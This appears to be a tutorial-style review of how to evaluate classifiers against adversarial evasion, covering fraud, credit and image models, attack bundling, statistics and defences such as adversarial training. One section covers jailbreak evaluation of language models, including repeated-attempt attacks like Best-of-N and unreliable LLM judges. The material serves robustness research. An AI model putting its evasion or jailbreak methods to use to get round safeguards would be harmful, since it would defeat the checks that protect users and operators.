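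Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum games for their setting because both sides can benefit from the same decision, as when a good college admits a good student. Applicants who deserved acceptance from the start may also spend money or effort changing their features. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) therefore measures the burden that a classifier places on the people it judges. A bank wants to make it as hard as possible for fraudsters to disguise themselves, but a college that makes its admission rule harder to game may also increase the burden on students it wants to admit.

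## Checking that the attack was strong enough and the sample large enough

A measured success rate is only a lower bound on a detector's vulnerability, because a better attack might disguise payments that this one couldn't. The cheapest disguise that an attack finds for a payment may cost more than the true minimum, so measured costs are upper bounds.

A weak attack can make the average cost of successful attacks too low or too high. The best attack on the bank's detector disguises 480 of the 800 flagged payments, a success rate of 60 percent, at an average cost of $7.80. A weaker attack that failed to disguise 120 of the payments needing a card would have a success rate of 45 percent and an average cost of $3.63. Another that disguised all 480 but bought an unnecessary card for 100 of them would have the correct success rate but an average cost of $11.97.

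Trying every combination of changes would remove the doubt, but is rarely practical. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Most evaluators therefore use heuristic attacks, which try only the changes that look promising.

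### Greedy search and exact search

Kireev and colleagues use Universal Greedy, a heuristic attack that rates each possible change by how far the change moves the classifier's score per unit of cost, then makes the one with the highest rating. If a new email domain lowers the score by 0.10 for $0.20 and a new card lowers it by 0.40 for $20, the ratings are 0.5 and 0.02 per dollar, so the attack changes the email domain first.

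The rating measures the effect of only one change at a time. If a new device and a new email domain lower the score only in combination, the search may rate neither as useful and buy a card for $20, although $0.30 would have been enough.

Kireev and colleagues tested three alternatives to their own rating on the IEEE-CIS card transactions. With a budget of $10, the success rate was 45.3 percent with their rating and between 42.4 and 45.3 percent with the others. With $30, the four success rates were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. The exact form of the rating therefore mattered little on this dataset.

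They also compared their greedy search with projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers. It calculates how a small change to each feature would affect the classifier's loss, takes a step in the direction that increases the loss most, and returns to the nearest permitted point if the step exceeds the budget. The attack requires a model with gradients, so the comparison covered only TabNet. The greedy search succeeded more often and at a lower cost, whether the gradient attack took 100 or 1,000 steps.

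One likely reason is that the type of card can't be changed in small steps. But Kireev and colleagues had to adapt the gradient attack to categories and costs themselves, and they concede that the comparison is not fully like for like. Attacks designed for tables might do better. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, uses such an attack, which combines gradient steps with a search.

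A more demanding test is to compare the cost of the greedy search's adversarial examples with the true minimum. On TabNet, they cost 1.03 times the minimum on average, compared with a mean of 1.80 times across all three types of model.

A few disguises cost over 100 times the minimum. No disguise on IEEE-CIS costs more than $20.30, so this can happen only when the search buys a card although a change costing $0.10 or $0.20 would have been enough. At most about 0.8 percent of disguises can cost more than 100 times the minimum, because the mean ratio is 1.80 and no ratio can be below 1. The greedy search therefore estimates the median cost well, but a few bad purchases can noticeably raise the mean.

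Even an exact search finds the cheapest successful change only among the changes it considers. For numeric features, Kireev and colleagues try only values on a grid. A coarser grid makes the search faster, but the search may then miss a cheaper successful change between two grid points.

In the phishing study, Allagan and colleagues compared a greedy attacker limited to 50 queries with exact search, using all 30 features and ordinary prices. The share of sites that survived a budget of 2 units was at most 8 percentage points higher against the greedy attacker, and the gap shrank quickly with more queries.

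### How close heuristic attacks come on images

Marro and Lombardi compared heuristic and exact attacks on about 2,250 pictures from each of two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They tried six attacks and random noise on each picture and kept the smallest change that worked. They then used an exact solver to find the smallest change that could work.

The seven methods together overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.09 percent for digits and 2.21 percent for photographs with thorough settings, and by 4.65 and 2.04 percent with faster settings. The faster version took about eight hours on a desktop computer, whereas the thorough version and the exact solver together took about 45,000 hours of processor time. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number, and dropping the noise and the simplest attack barely changed how well the results predicted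 the true distances.

These results may not hold for larger models. The exact solver is so slow that Marro and Lombardi used networks with only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The networks given standard training on photographs were right only 48 to 56 percent of the time. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12 to 16 percent of examples for which the solver did not find a proven minimum, and heuristic attacks may do worse on those.

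### Budgets, implementations and success criteria

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues describe three inconsistencies in how researchers test attacks. Some researchers report the success rate at a fixed distance while others report the median distance, so readers can't compare their results directly. Programmers rewrite attacks for public libraries without checking them against the original code. Some attacks also use far more computation than others, for instance by restarting from several points.

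*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers and allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per picture. A forward pass computes the model's answer and a backward pass computes a gradient. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks need several passes per step.

For each picture, they took the smallest successful change any attack found as the best known result. They then gave each attack an optimality score based on the area under its curve of robust accuracy against distance. A score of 100 percent means the attack matched the best known result on every picture. The table shows how much the score of one attack, APGD, depended on who had programmed it.

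| Dataset and distance | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L₁ | original code, 90.9% | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 26% |
| ImageNet, L₂ | AdvLib, 95.9% | original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, L_∞ | AdvLib, 97% | original code, 39.1% |

The Toolbox version started from five random points by default instead of one, and used up its passes before it could try smaller distances. On ImageNet, the two versions used different loss functions, and the original code was weaker, so using the original code does not guarantee a strong attack.

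A weak attack can still have a high success rate. With no limit on distance, the Toolbox version of APGD fooled the CIFAR-10 models on 98.8 percent of pictures, but many of its adversarial examples were much further from the original than necessary. An evaluator who used it to estimate how much a picture must change to fool the models would overestimate how hard they are to attack.

### Combining attacks input by input

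None of the attacks in *AttackBench* reached 100 percent optimality, so each missed something that another found. An evaluator can make up for this by running several attacks and counting an input as overturned if any of them succeeds. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling.

Suppose the bank's evaluator runs two attacks on the 800 flagged payments. The first disguises 420 and the second 400, and 340 payments are in both groups. Together, the attacks disguise 420 + 400 − 340 = 480 payments.

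| How the evaluator combines the attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the two rates | 51.25% |
| Higher of the two rates | 52.5% |
| Any success on each payment | 60% |

Only the last figure describes a fraudster who can use both methods. Goodfellow notes that reporting the highest single rate can understate the true rate by almost 100 percentage points when there are many attacks. For example, if each of 100 attacks fooled a different 1 percent of inputs, the highest rate would be 1 percent, but an attacker with all 100 could fool the classifier every time. Likewise, the evaluator keeps the cheapest successful disguise of each payment to estimate cost, or the most profitable one to estimate utility.

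Averaging is even less informative when the attacks have different limits. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examines a large comparison of attacks and defences for image classifiers. The comparison averaged results across attacks that measured changes in different ways. According to Carlini, a reported robustness of 60 percent meant that an attacker who picked a distance measure at random, and then a random attack for that measure, would fail 60 percent of the time. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random. The averages also ranked one defence above another that holds up better against the strongest attacks.

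DEEPSEC also used different denominators for different attacks' success rates. One attack had a success rate of 39 percent against a defended model, while a stronger attack had a rate of only 16.3 percent. The first rate covered only the 134 inputs that had already fooled an undefended model, and the second covered all 1,000. The first attack therefore succeeded on about 52 inputs and the second on 163.

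Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built 576 attacks by recombining the parts of known ones. They found that the best attack depended on the data, the model and the attacker's limits, which is a good reason not to rely on a single attack. They compared each attack with the lowest accuracy that any of them achieved at each budget. No single attack in the set can go below that reference, but counting an input as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it can lower accuracy further, as it does for the bank's two attacks.

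### Adapting the attack to the defence

An attack that works well on one detector may fail on another for reasons that have little to do with security. Universal Greedy, for instance, relies on the detector's score. If the bank showed outsiders only a score of 0 or 1, most single changes would leave the score at 1, so the search would have nothing to guide it. Its success rate would fall, although every disguise that worked before would still work. A fraudster could switch to a search that needs only the verdict, like the one Lowd and Meek used against spam filters.

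Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that many defences for image classifiers seemed robust only because they made gradient-based attacks fail, and that more rigorous evaluations later broke them. An evaluator therefore has to find out how a defence works and design an attack that gets around it.

An evaluation of a defense should at least run the attack on the defended model. Carlini found that DEEPSEC instead created adversarial examples for an undefended model and tried them on the defended ones. This shows whether those examples still work, but not whether an attacker could find new ones that do.

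Errors in the evaluation code can have the same effect as a weak attack. Carlini reran one of the simplest attacks in DEEPSEC with a different implementation, and its success rate rose from 30.4 to 66 percent. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a bug in the evaluation code of a defence published at a leading security conference. Changing one line reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

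Checklists help to find such errors, but passing one proves little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item on its list.

### Checking results at several budgets

Measuring the success rate at several budgets can reveal a broken attack. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so the success rate of a sound attack should never fall as the budget grows. DEEPSEC failed this check on handwritten digits, where an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.6 of its range succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2.

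Kireev and colleagues' results contain a smaller anomaly of this kind. For two of the alternative ratings on IEEE-CIS, the success rate was about 2 percentage points lower with an unlimited budget than with a $30 budget, even though $30 already pays for every possible change. A difference of 1 or 2 points between ratings may therefore have causes other than the quality of the search.

Cinà and colleagues point out that attacks, like classifiers, can do well at one distance and poorly at another, so a curve is a fairer way to compare them too. With images, the far end of the curve also helps check the attack, because an attack with no distance limit should always succeed. One implementation in *AttackBench* fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only about 38 percent of pictures even with no distance limit, so most of its failures came from the attack rather than the models' resistance.

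### How many inputs are enough

A success rate also depends on which inputs happen to be in the test set. If an attack overturns a share p of n eligible inputs, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n).

For the bank, 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/800) = 0.034, so the interval is 60 ± 3.4 percent, or from 56.6 to 63.4 percent. The sample size is 800 because the detector misses 200 of the 1,000 payments, and those contain no information about the attack. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would require about 9,200 eligible payments, or about 11,500 fraudulent payments with a detector that flags 80 percent of fraud.

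The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent. If an attack failed on all 300 inputs in a test, the formula would give an interval of zero width. But an attack with a true success rate of 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row, so the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 1 percent.

Altering the same payment several times does not make the sample larger. If the attack produces five versions of each of the 800 payments, the evaluator has 4,000 results but only 800 independent payments. Putting n = 4,000 into the formula would make the interval too narrow.

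Randomized attacks also give different results from run to run, even on the same inputs. Carlini ran one of DEEPSEC's attacks 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7 percent with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Drawing a new sample of 1,000 inputs each time would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. DEEPSEC reported no such variation, and many of the differences between its attacks could have been due to chance. An evaluator should repeat a randomized attack several times and report the spread.

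If an attack is weak, even a narrow confidence interval can miss the true success rate. Suppose an attack finds disguises for 360 of the 800 payments when 480 could be disguised. The interval runs from about 41.6 to 48.4 percent and excludes the true rate of 60 percent. Testing more payments would only narrow the interval around 45 percent.

### Comparing two models

Testing two models on the same inputs can reveal smaller differences than testing them on separate samples. Suppose the bank has two detectors, A and B, that flag the same 700 fraudulent payments. The attack succeeds against A for 420 of them (60 percent) and against B for 385 (55 percent).

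| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against A | 340 | 80 |
| Fails against A | 45 | 235 |

If these results came from two separate samples of 700 payments, two equally vulnerable detectors would differ by chance by at least 5 points about 6 percent of the time. Many researchers would not count such a difference as sufficient evidence that one detector is more vulnerable.

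McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the 125 payments on which the results differ. If the detectors were equally vulnerable, each of these payments would be as likely to evade only A as only B, and a split at least as uneven as 80 to 45 would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that this attack works better against A.

Allagan and colleagues attacked all four of their phishing detectors on the same 300 sites, which makes paired comparisons possible, but they published a separate interval for each model. For the normalised area under the survival curve, the interval was 0.068 to 0.084 for logistic regression and 0.082 to 0.101 for the random forest. Their slight overlap does not mean that the difference is due to chance. A better test would calculate the difference for each site and find an interval for the average difference.

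### Intervals for costs and gains

Costs and gains are often very uneven, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of a mean can give absurd results. For the 99 loan applicants who pay $0.10 and the one who pays $10,000, the usual 95 percent interval for the mean runs from about −$95 to $295, even though no applicant can pay a negative amount.

The bootstrap avoids this by drawing new samples from the data:

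1. Draw as many inputs as there are in the sample, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average cost, or any other measure, for this new sample.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

For the loan applicants, the range is about $0.10 to $300. It is this wide because the mean depends almost entirely on the $10,000 applicant, who is missing from about 37 percent of the new samples and appears two or more times in others. The range may still be too narrow, because the bootstrap can't add high-cost applicants who aren't in the original data.

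For the bank, the evaluator should draw from all 800 eligible payments, not just the 480 successes, because the number of successes is also uncertain. This gives an interval of roughly $6.90 to $8.70 for the average cost. Each draw should keep a payment's cost and gain together, since the payments that are expensive to disguise are also the most valuable.

### Repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works can reach a high success rate if the evaluator gives it many attempts and counts any success. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

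1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64 percent. In practice the success rate usually rises more slowly, because attempts tend to succeed on the same easy inputs. At least one of Lan and colleagues' four attack texts worked on 46.3 percent of inputs, but if the texts' results had been independent, the figure would have been 48 percent or more.

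Comparing two attacks is unfair when one gets 20 attempts and the other gets one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which AI system is safer, or which attack is better, rest on success rates that are not comparable or do not measure what they should. Its main example is jailbreaking, which means trying to make a language model produce content it normally refuses to produce.

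### Unreliable judges of success

In the bank example, the payment's true class and the detector's output determine whether an attack succeeded. In jailbreaking, success depends on whether the model's answer is harmful, and researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide this. If the judge sometimes flags harmless answers, more attempts make a false success more likely. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of reporting at least one success after 1,000 harmless answers, and is almost certain to do so after 10,000.

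In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that a first judge had marked as harmful. The answers came from four language models under five attacks. By the paper's counts, the people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

Those four judges would probably do better on ordinary answers, because the test contained only answers that the first judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any judge would mark as harmless. But the tested answers are the kind that matter for the success rate, since every reported success is an answer that a judge has marked as harmful.

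The paper corrects the success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of answers marked as harmful that really are harmful. With a precision of 30 percent, a reported rate of 90 percent becomes 27 percent. The correction can change the ranking of attacks. In one example, Best-of-N, an attack that can send up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

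Collecting several flagged answers to each request also helps. If 30 percent of flagged answers are actually harmful and the judge's errors are independent, at least one of five will be harmful 83 percent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request may misread similar answers in the same way. Adding more judges is less useful, because for some requests the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

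## Comparing defences

A defence usually makes a classifier rely less on the features that attackers can change, which tends to reduce its accuracy. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much each defence reduces both the attacker's success and profit and the classifier's accuracy.

A fair comparison uses the same attacker for every model, with the same cost function, feasible set and source class. The evaluator reruns the attack on each defended model, then reports the model's clean accuracy and, for a range of budgets or margins, the attack's success rate, average cost and average utility.

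Small differences in the attacker's rules can greatly change the results. *FraudBench* tested attacks on a neural network that predicts loan defaults, with the same limit on the size of each change. One attack ignored the formula that links a loan's instalment to its amount, interest rate and term, and the researchers discarded the impossible applications afterwards. On average, only 3.7 of the remaining applications changed the network's answer. When the attack recalculated the instalment after each step and changed only features that a borrower controls, the number rose to 2,832. But on the IEEE-CIS card transactions, restricting the attacker to features that a fraudster controls cut the number from 94 to 4. Results for two defences are therefore comparable only if the attacker followed the same rules against both.

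### Two reference models

Kireev and colleagues compare every defence with two simple models. One has no defence. In the other, the masked model, they set to zero every feature that the attacker can change, which makes the model immune to the assumed attack.

| Dataset | Undefended model | Masked model | Guessing | Accuracy lost by masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% | 7.0 points |
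| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% | 12.4 points |
| TwitterBot | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% | 0.2 points |

A useful defence has to be harder to attack than the undefended model and more accurate than the masked one. If it is no harder to attack, the owner could drop it and normally get better accuracy. If it is less accurate than the masked model, the owner could mask the features instead and get a model that is more accurate and immune.

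On TwitterBot, masking lowers accuracy only from 77.5 to 77.3 percent. The masked model is immune to the attack, so another defence could improve on it only by being more accurate, and there is almost no room for that. Kireev and colleagues tested their defences only on the other two datasets. HomeCredit leaves the most room for improvement, because the attacker can change 28 of its 33 features and a model using only the other five does little better than guessing.

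These averages hide large differences between types of model. On the card data, undefended boosted trees have an accuracy of 83 percent, TabNet 77 percent and logistic regression 62 percent. The defences in the study need a model with gradients, and the training settings Kireev and colleagues list are for TabNet. A bank that uses boosted trees would lose about six percentage points of accuracy by switching to TabNet, even before adding a defence. It should therefore compare the defended TabNet with its own trees as well as with an undefended TabNet.

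The masked model is immune only to the attack it was built to resist. If fraudsters can also change the payment amount, a model that still uses the amount is no longer safe.

### Two versions of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on altered inputs. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found it in 18 studies, more than any other defence for tabular data. In the version that Kireev and colleagues use for a fixed budget, each round of training has three steps:

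1. Take a batch of training inputs.
2. For each input x, look for the altered input x' that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible while keeping c(x, x') ≤ ε.
3. Adjust the classifier to reduce its loss on these altered inputs.

If θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, f_θ for its score and ℓ for the loss, training tries to solve

min over θ of the average of [max ℓ(f_θ(x'), y), subject to c(x, x') ≤ ε].

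To save time, Kireev and colleagues search with 20 steps of projected gradient descent instead of the greedy attack. Gradient descent requires changes that can be arbitrarily small, but a fraudster either buys a new card or doesn't. They therefore allow fractions of a change during training, at a proportional price. If switching to another card type costs $20, switching halfway costs $10.

The enlarged set includes every disguise that a real attacker could afford, but also impossible ones. A real fraudster can do no more with $10 than with $1, but in training $10 pays for half a new card and $1 for a twentieth. The formula also puts no upper limit on the columns that encode categories. Changing the device costs $0.10, so a training budget of $10 could raise a device column that normally holds 0 or 1 to as much as 200. Training on these impossible inputs may reduce accuracy without stopping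 any real fraud.

The utility-bounded version replaces the fixed budget with a profit-seeking attacker's budget for each input, g(x) − τ, where g(x) is the attacker's gain and τ is the profit margin they require. If the gain is below the margin, the classifier trains on the unaltered input. The defence therefore concentrates on the inputs that are worth most to an attacker. Raising τ weakens the defence, because the classifier then trains only against attackers who require a large profit.

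### Defences against matching and mismatched attackers

A defender may not know whether attackers have a fixed budget or aim for a certain profit, so Kireev and colleagues tested each defence against both kinds of attacker.

| Defence | Cost-bounded attacker | Utility-bounded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-bounded | works on both datasets up to the training budget | helps on IEEE-CIS, but does little on HomeCredit and can make matters worse |
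| Utility-bounded | helps on both datasets | helps on both datasets |

An attacker with a fixed budget profited against the cost-bounded defence only by spending more than the budget assumed in training. Underestimating the attacker's budget can be expensive, as with the HomeCredit model that Kireev and colleagues trained against a $10 budget and attacked with a $1,000 one.

The utility-bounded defence reduced both the success rate and the utility of attackers who aimed for a profit. On the card data, these attackers succeeded only if they accepted less profit than the margin used in training. On HomeCredit, models trained with margins below $500,000 did not fully stop attackers who wanted more than that, although the training should have covered them.

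On HomeCredit, training with even a loose margin of $1 million reduced the attack's success rate by 40 percent without affecting accuracy. This is surprising because training included no attacks on loans below $1 million. However, for a loan of $1.2 million, the simulated attacker had a budget of $200,000, enough to raise the credit score 20 times at $10,000 each. A few such loans may have trained the model to rely less on changeable features for every applicant.

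The utility-bounded defence also made models harder to attack with a fixed budget, and smaller margins gave more protection. Attackers could still raise their success rate on both datasets by spending more, but this increased their utility only on HomeCredit.

The cost-bounded defence worked less well against attackers who aimed for a profit. On the card data it helped, and larger training budgets helped more, but with a budget of $30 it lost so much accuracy that the masked model was the better choice. On HomeCredit, the defended models were always better than the masked one, but hardly more resistant than the undefended one.

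The prices probably explain the difference between the datasets. A card fraudster can never spend more than $20.30 on a disguise, however much a payment is worth, so training with a $30 budget covers every attack. An applicant for a $600,000 loan who wants a profit of $300,000 can spend the other $300,000, which is 30 times the largest fixed budget that Kireev and colleagues list for training on HomeCredit.

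The worst result came from a HomeCredit model trained with a budget of $4,000, which is not in the paper's list of settings. Attackers who aimed for a profit had a higher utility against this model than against the undefended one. If this utility is an average over successful attacks only, it could have risen because the defence blocked attacks on small loans but not on large ones, and the total profit may have fallen. But the utilities published for this kind of attacker look more like averages over all attempts. If so, attackers gained more per attempt and the defence left the lender worse off.

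### Reading the trade-off curves

Kireev and colleagues compare the defences by training each at several strengths and plotting every model as a point, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and the attacker's success rate or utility on the vertical axis. Comparing only one model from each defence would be arbitrary, because a cost-bounded model trained with a bound of $30 might be more resistant and less accurate than a utility-bounded model trained with a margin of $200 only because of those settings. The points for each defence are connected to form a curve. If one curve lies entirely below the other, the attacker has a lower success rate or utility against that defence at every level of accuracy.

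For attackers who aim for a profit, the utility-bounded defence consistently has the better curve. For attackers with a fixed budget, the cost-bounded defence is better when the budget is small, and the utility-bounded defence is better when it is largest. Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective should choose the utility-bounded defence.

This advice is sensible if the defender knows what each change costs the attacker and what each success is worth, which Kireev and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The utility-bounded defence needs an estimate of the attacker's gain for every training input, whereas the cost-bounded one needs only the cost of each change and a budget. If a lender counts the whole loan as gain for an applicant who intends to repay it, the defence will guard against attacks that would cost the applicant more than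 they would gain.

The advice is also weaker when attackers can change the gain. When Kireev and colleagues let card fraudsters alter payment amounts, both defences still reduced the fraudsters' success and profit. The cost-bounded models behaved much as before, but some utility-bounded models trained with large margins were more resistant than those trained with small ones, the reverse of what should happen. The researchers suggest this is because the training assumed a constant gain. A bank whose customers choose their payment amounts could not rely on the margin to control the strength of the utility-bounded defence.

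### Building costs into decision trees

Adversarial training with gradients does not work for decision trees, because their scores change in steps. Chen and colleagues instead build the attacker's costs into how a tree grows. A tree divides the data according to whether a feature is above or below a threshold, and ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the classes. For each possible threshold, their method finds the training points that an attacker could push across it, given the limits on each feature. It assigns these points one at a time to whichever side makes the separation worse, then picks the threshold that best separates the classes after this simulated attack.

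They illustrate the idea with six points. An ordinary threshold separates the two classes perfectly, but an attacker can push two points across it, which reduces accuracy to 67 percent. Another threshold misclassifies one point even without an attack, but the attacker cannot push any point across it, so accuracy stays at 83 percent.

Chen and colleagues trained 19 models in this way to detect spam links on Twitter, using different limits. They also trained three models with an earlier method that lets the attacker move every feature equally far. An exact solver then found the lowest-cost way to evade each model. The table shows a selection. Moving a feature across its whole range costs 1 unit if the feature is negligible-cost, 2 if it is low-cost and 4 if it is medium-cost.

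| Model and limits used in training | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Same limit for all features, 3% of the range | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for all features, 10% of the range | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, from 0 to 8% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, from 0 to 12% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
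| Cost-aware, from 0 to 32% | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |
| Cost-aware, from 3 to 9% | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that their best model made evasion 10.6 times as costly as it was against the undefended model. The model with an equal limit of 10 percent scores highest on that measure alone, at 15.6 times, but it wrongly flagged 12 percent of legitimate links. The comparison between the last model in the table and the one with an equal limit of 3 percent is stronger evidence for cost-aware training, because the cost-aware model is more accurate, raises fewer false alarms and is more costly to evade.

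Preparing for a stronger attacker can also make a model easier to evade. In the table, widening the limits from 8 to 32 percent lowered accuracy by more than four points and reduced the cost of evasion to about a third. A defender therefore has to try several limits and measure the result of each.

Part of the improvement may come from model size, since the undefended model had 30 trees and the others had 150 deeper ones. A cost of 0.104 is also still low, equivalent to moving one feature of negligible cost by about a tenth of its range.

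*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) defends tree models more simply, by adding altered inputs equal in number to a quarter of the training set and retraining. This reduced XGBoost's accuracy on unaltered inputs by only 0.1 percentage points. A random forest that already resisted the attack moderately well became worse at handling moderate changes, because the changes used in training were too large. The wide limits in the spam study had a similar effect.

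Retraining XGBoost also lowered its accuracy under the ZOO attack from 97.7 to 92.8 percent. ZOO estimates gradients from the model's scores, but the original model's scores changed in steps too coarse for this to work. Retraining made the scores smoother. The original model's high accuracy under ZOO was therefore partly due to the attack's failure to estimate gradients.

### Defences against unfamiliar attacks

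A defence may work only against attacks like those it was trained on. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested this on data from the loan platform Lending Club. They trained logistic regression and two kinds of neural network against several attacks, then tested each model against attacks not used in its training. The attacks could alter only features that an applicant controls.

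Training against one attack greatly improved resistance to that attack and to others that use gradients. It helped much less against salt-and-pepper noise, which makes large random changes without using gradients. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection and preserved performance on unaltered applications.

Random noise is a poor model of an applicant who wants a loan, so a defence that is weak against noise is not necessarily weak against fraud. But this weakness shows that a defence can fail against changes that look different from those it was trained on. An evaluator should test each defence against at least one attack not used in its training, as Kireev and colleagues did by swapping the two objectives.

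*FraudBench* compares adversarial training with a simple check that moves extreme values back into the normal range. It measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most frauds with few false alarms. This measure suits data in which fraud is rare. The table shows the results for a neural network under attack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Moving extreme values |
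|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS card transactions | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov, simulated card transactions | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training performed best on all three datasets, although the improvement on IEEE-CIS was not much larger than the variation between runs. Moving extreme values did not help on any of them. On a fourth dataset, with anonymised features and no rules about which changes are possible, neither defence improved on the undefended network. The comparison lists only performance under attack, not how much each defence reduced performance on unaltered data.

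*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) also measures the lender's expected loss. Small changes to applications reduced a credit model's ability to rank applicants by risk and raised the expected loss by about 5 percent. Adversarial training reversed much of the damage. Expected loss is the probability of default, times the amount owed, times the share that the lender cannot recover. If the probability comes from the model under attack, this measure can mislead, because an applicant who gets the model to underestimate their risk also lowers the calculated loss. Calculating the loss from what borrowers actually repay avoids this problem.

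### A defended version of the bank's detector

Suppose the bank trains a defended detector and sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags the same share of honest payments as the old one. The new detector flags 720 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments, down from 800. The attack succeeds for 144 of those 720, so the success rate falls from 60 percent to 144/720 = 20 percent. Each successful payment is worth $200 and needs a disguise that costs $20.30, leaving a profit of $179.70. The fraudster's total profit from disguised payments falls from $50,256 to 144 × $179.70 = $25,877.

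With the defence, the number of frauds that get through falls from 680 to 424, or by 38 percent. The success rate falls by two thirds, but it leaves out the frauds that pass without any disguise, which now number 280, 80 more than before.

The average utility rises from $104.70 to $179.70 because the detector now stops all the disguised $60 payments, leaving only $200 payments in the average. The rise does not mean that the defence made fraud more attractive. The average cost rises from $7.80 to $20.30 for a similar reason. If the 144 payments are among the 180 that already needed a new card, disguising them costs no more than before.

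If fraudsters disguise every payment they can, the detector stops 576 frauds with the defence and 320 without it. A bank that looked only at clean performance would still reject the defence, because the share of frauds that the detector flags falls from 80 to 72 percent.

Total profit from disguised payments describes the threat better than any of these figures, but it leaves out the 80 additional frauds that pass unaltered, whose full value the fraudster keeps. This profit falls by $24,379, so if the 80 frauds are worth more than about $305 each on average, the fraudster earns more in total after the bank introduces the defence.

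Merging the figures into one score would hide these differences. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* presents AURORA, a tool that combines the success rate of targeted attacks, the share of answers that change and the relative loss of accuracy. The first two give less weight to unrealistic changes. A single score saves users from choosing and interpreting several measures. But the bank cannot tell from the score whether a detector improved because it resists disguises or because fewer payments are worth disguising, and none of the score's three parts is measured in dollars.

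The bank also needs to compare the defended detector with a masked one, which ignores the device, email domain and card type. Suppose the masked detector flags 650 of the 1,000 frauds. The defended detector passes the test of being more accurate on unaltered payments, where it stops 720 frauds, but under a full attack it stops only 576, fewer than the masked one. If fraudsters disguise a random share q of their payments, the defended detector stops 720 − 144 × q frauds, which is more than the masked one stops if q is below about 49 percent.

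The table below gives the results for two budgets, assuming that the attack always finds the cheapest disguise. With a budget of $10, the defended detector lets the fewest frauds through, but with $30 the masked detector does. The bank should accompany such a table with the prices, the decision threshold, the false-positive rate, the value of the frauds that pass unaltered and the uncertainty of each rate. For the defended detector's success rate of 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 percentage points either way.

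| Detector | Frauds flagged before the attack | Budget | Success rate | Average cost | Average utility | Total profit from disguised frauds | All frauds that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 800 | $10 | 37.5% | $0.30 | $59.70 | $17,910 | 500 |
| Undefended | 800 | $30 | 60% | $7.80 | $104.70 | $50,256 | 680 |
| Defended | 720 | $10 | 0% | none | none | $0 | 280 |
| Defended | 720 | $30 | 20% | $20.30 | $179.70 | $25,877 | 424 |
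| Masked | 650 | any | 0% | none | none | $0 | 350 |
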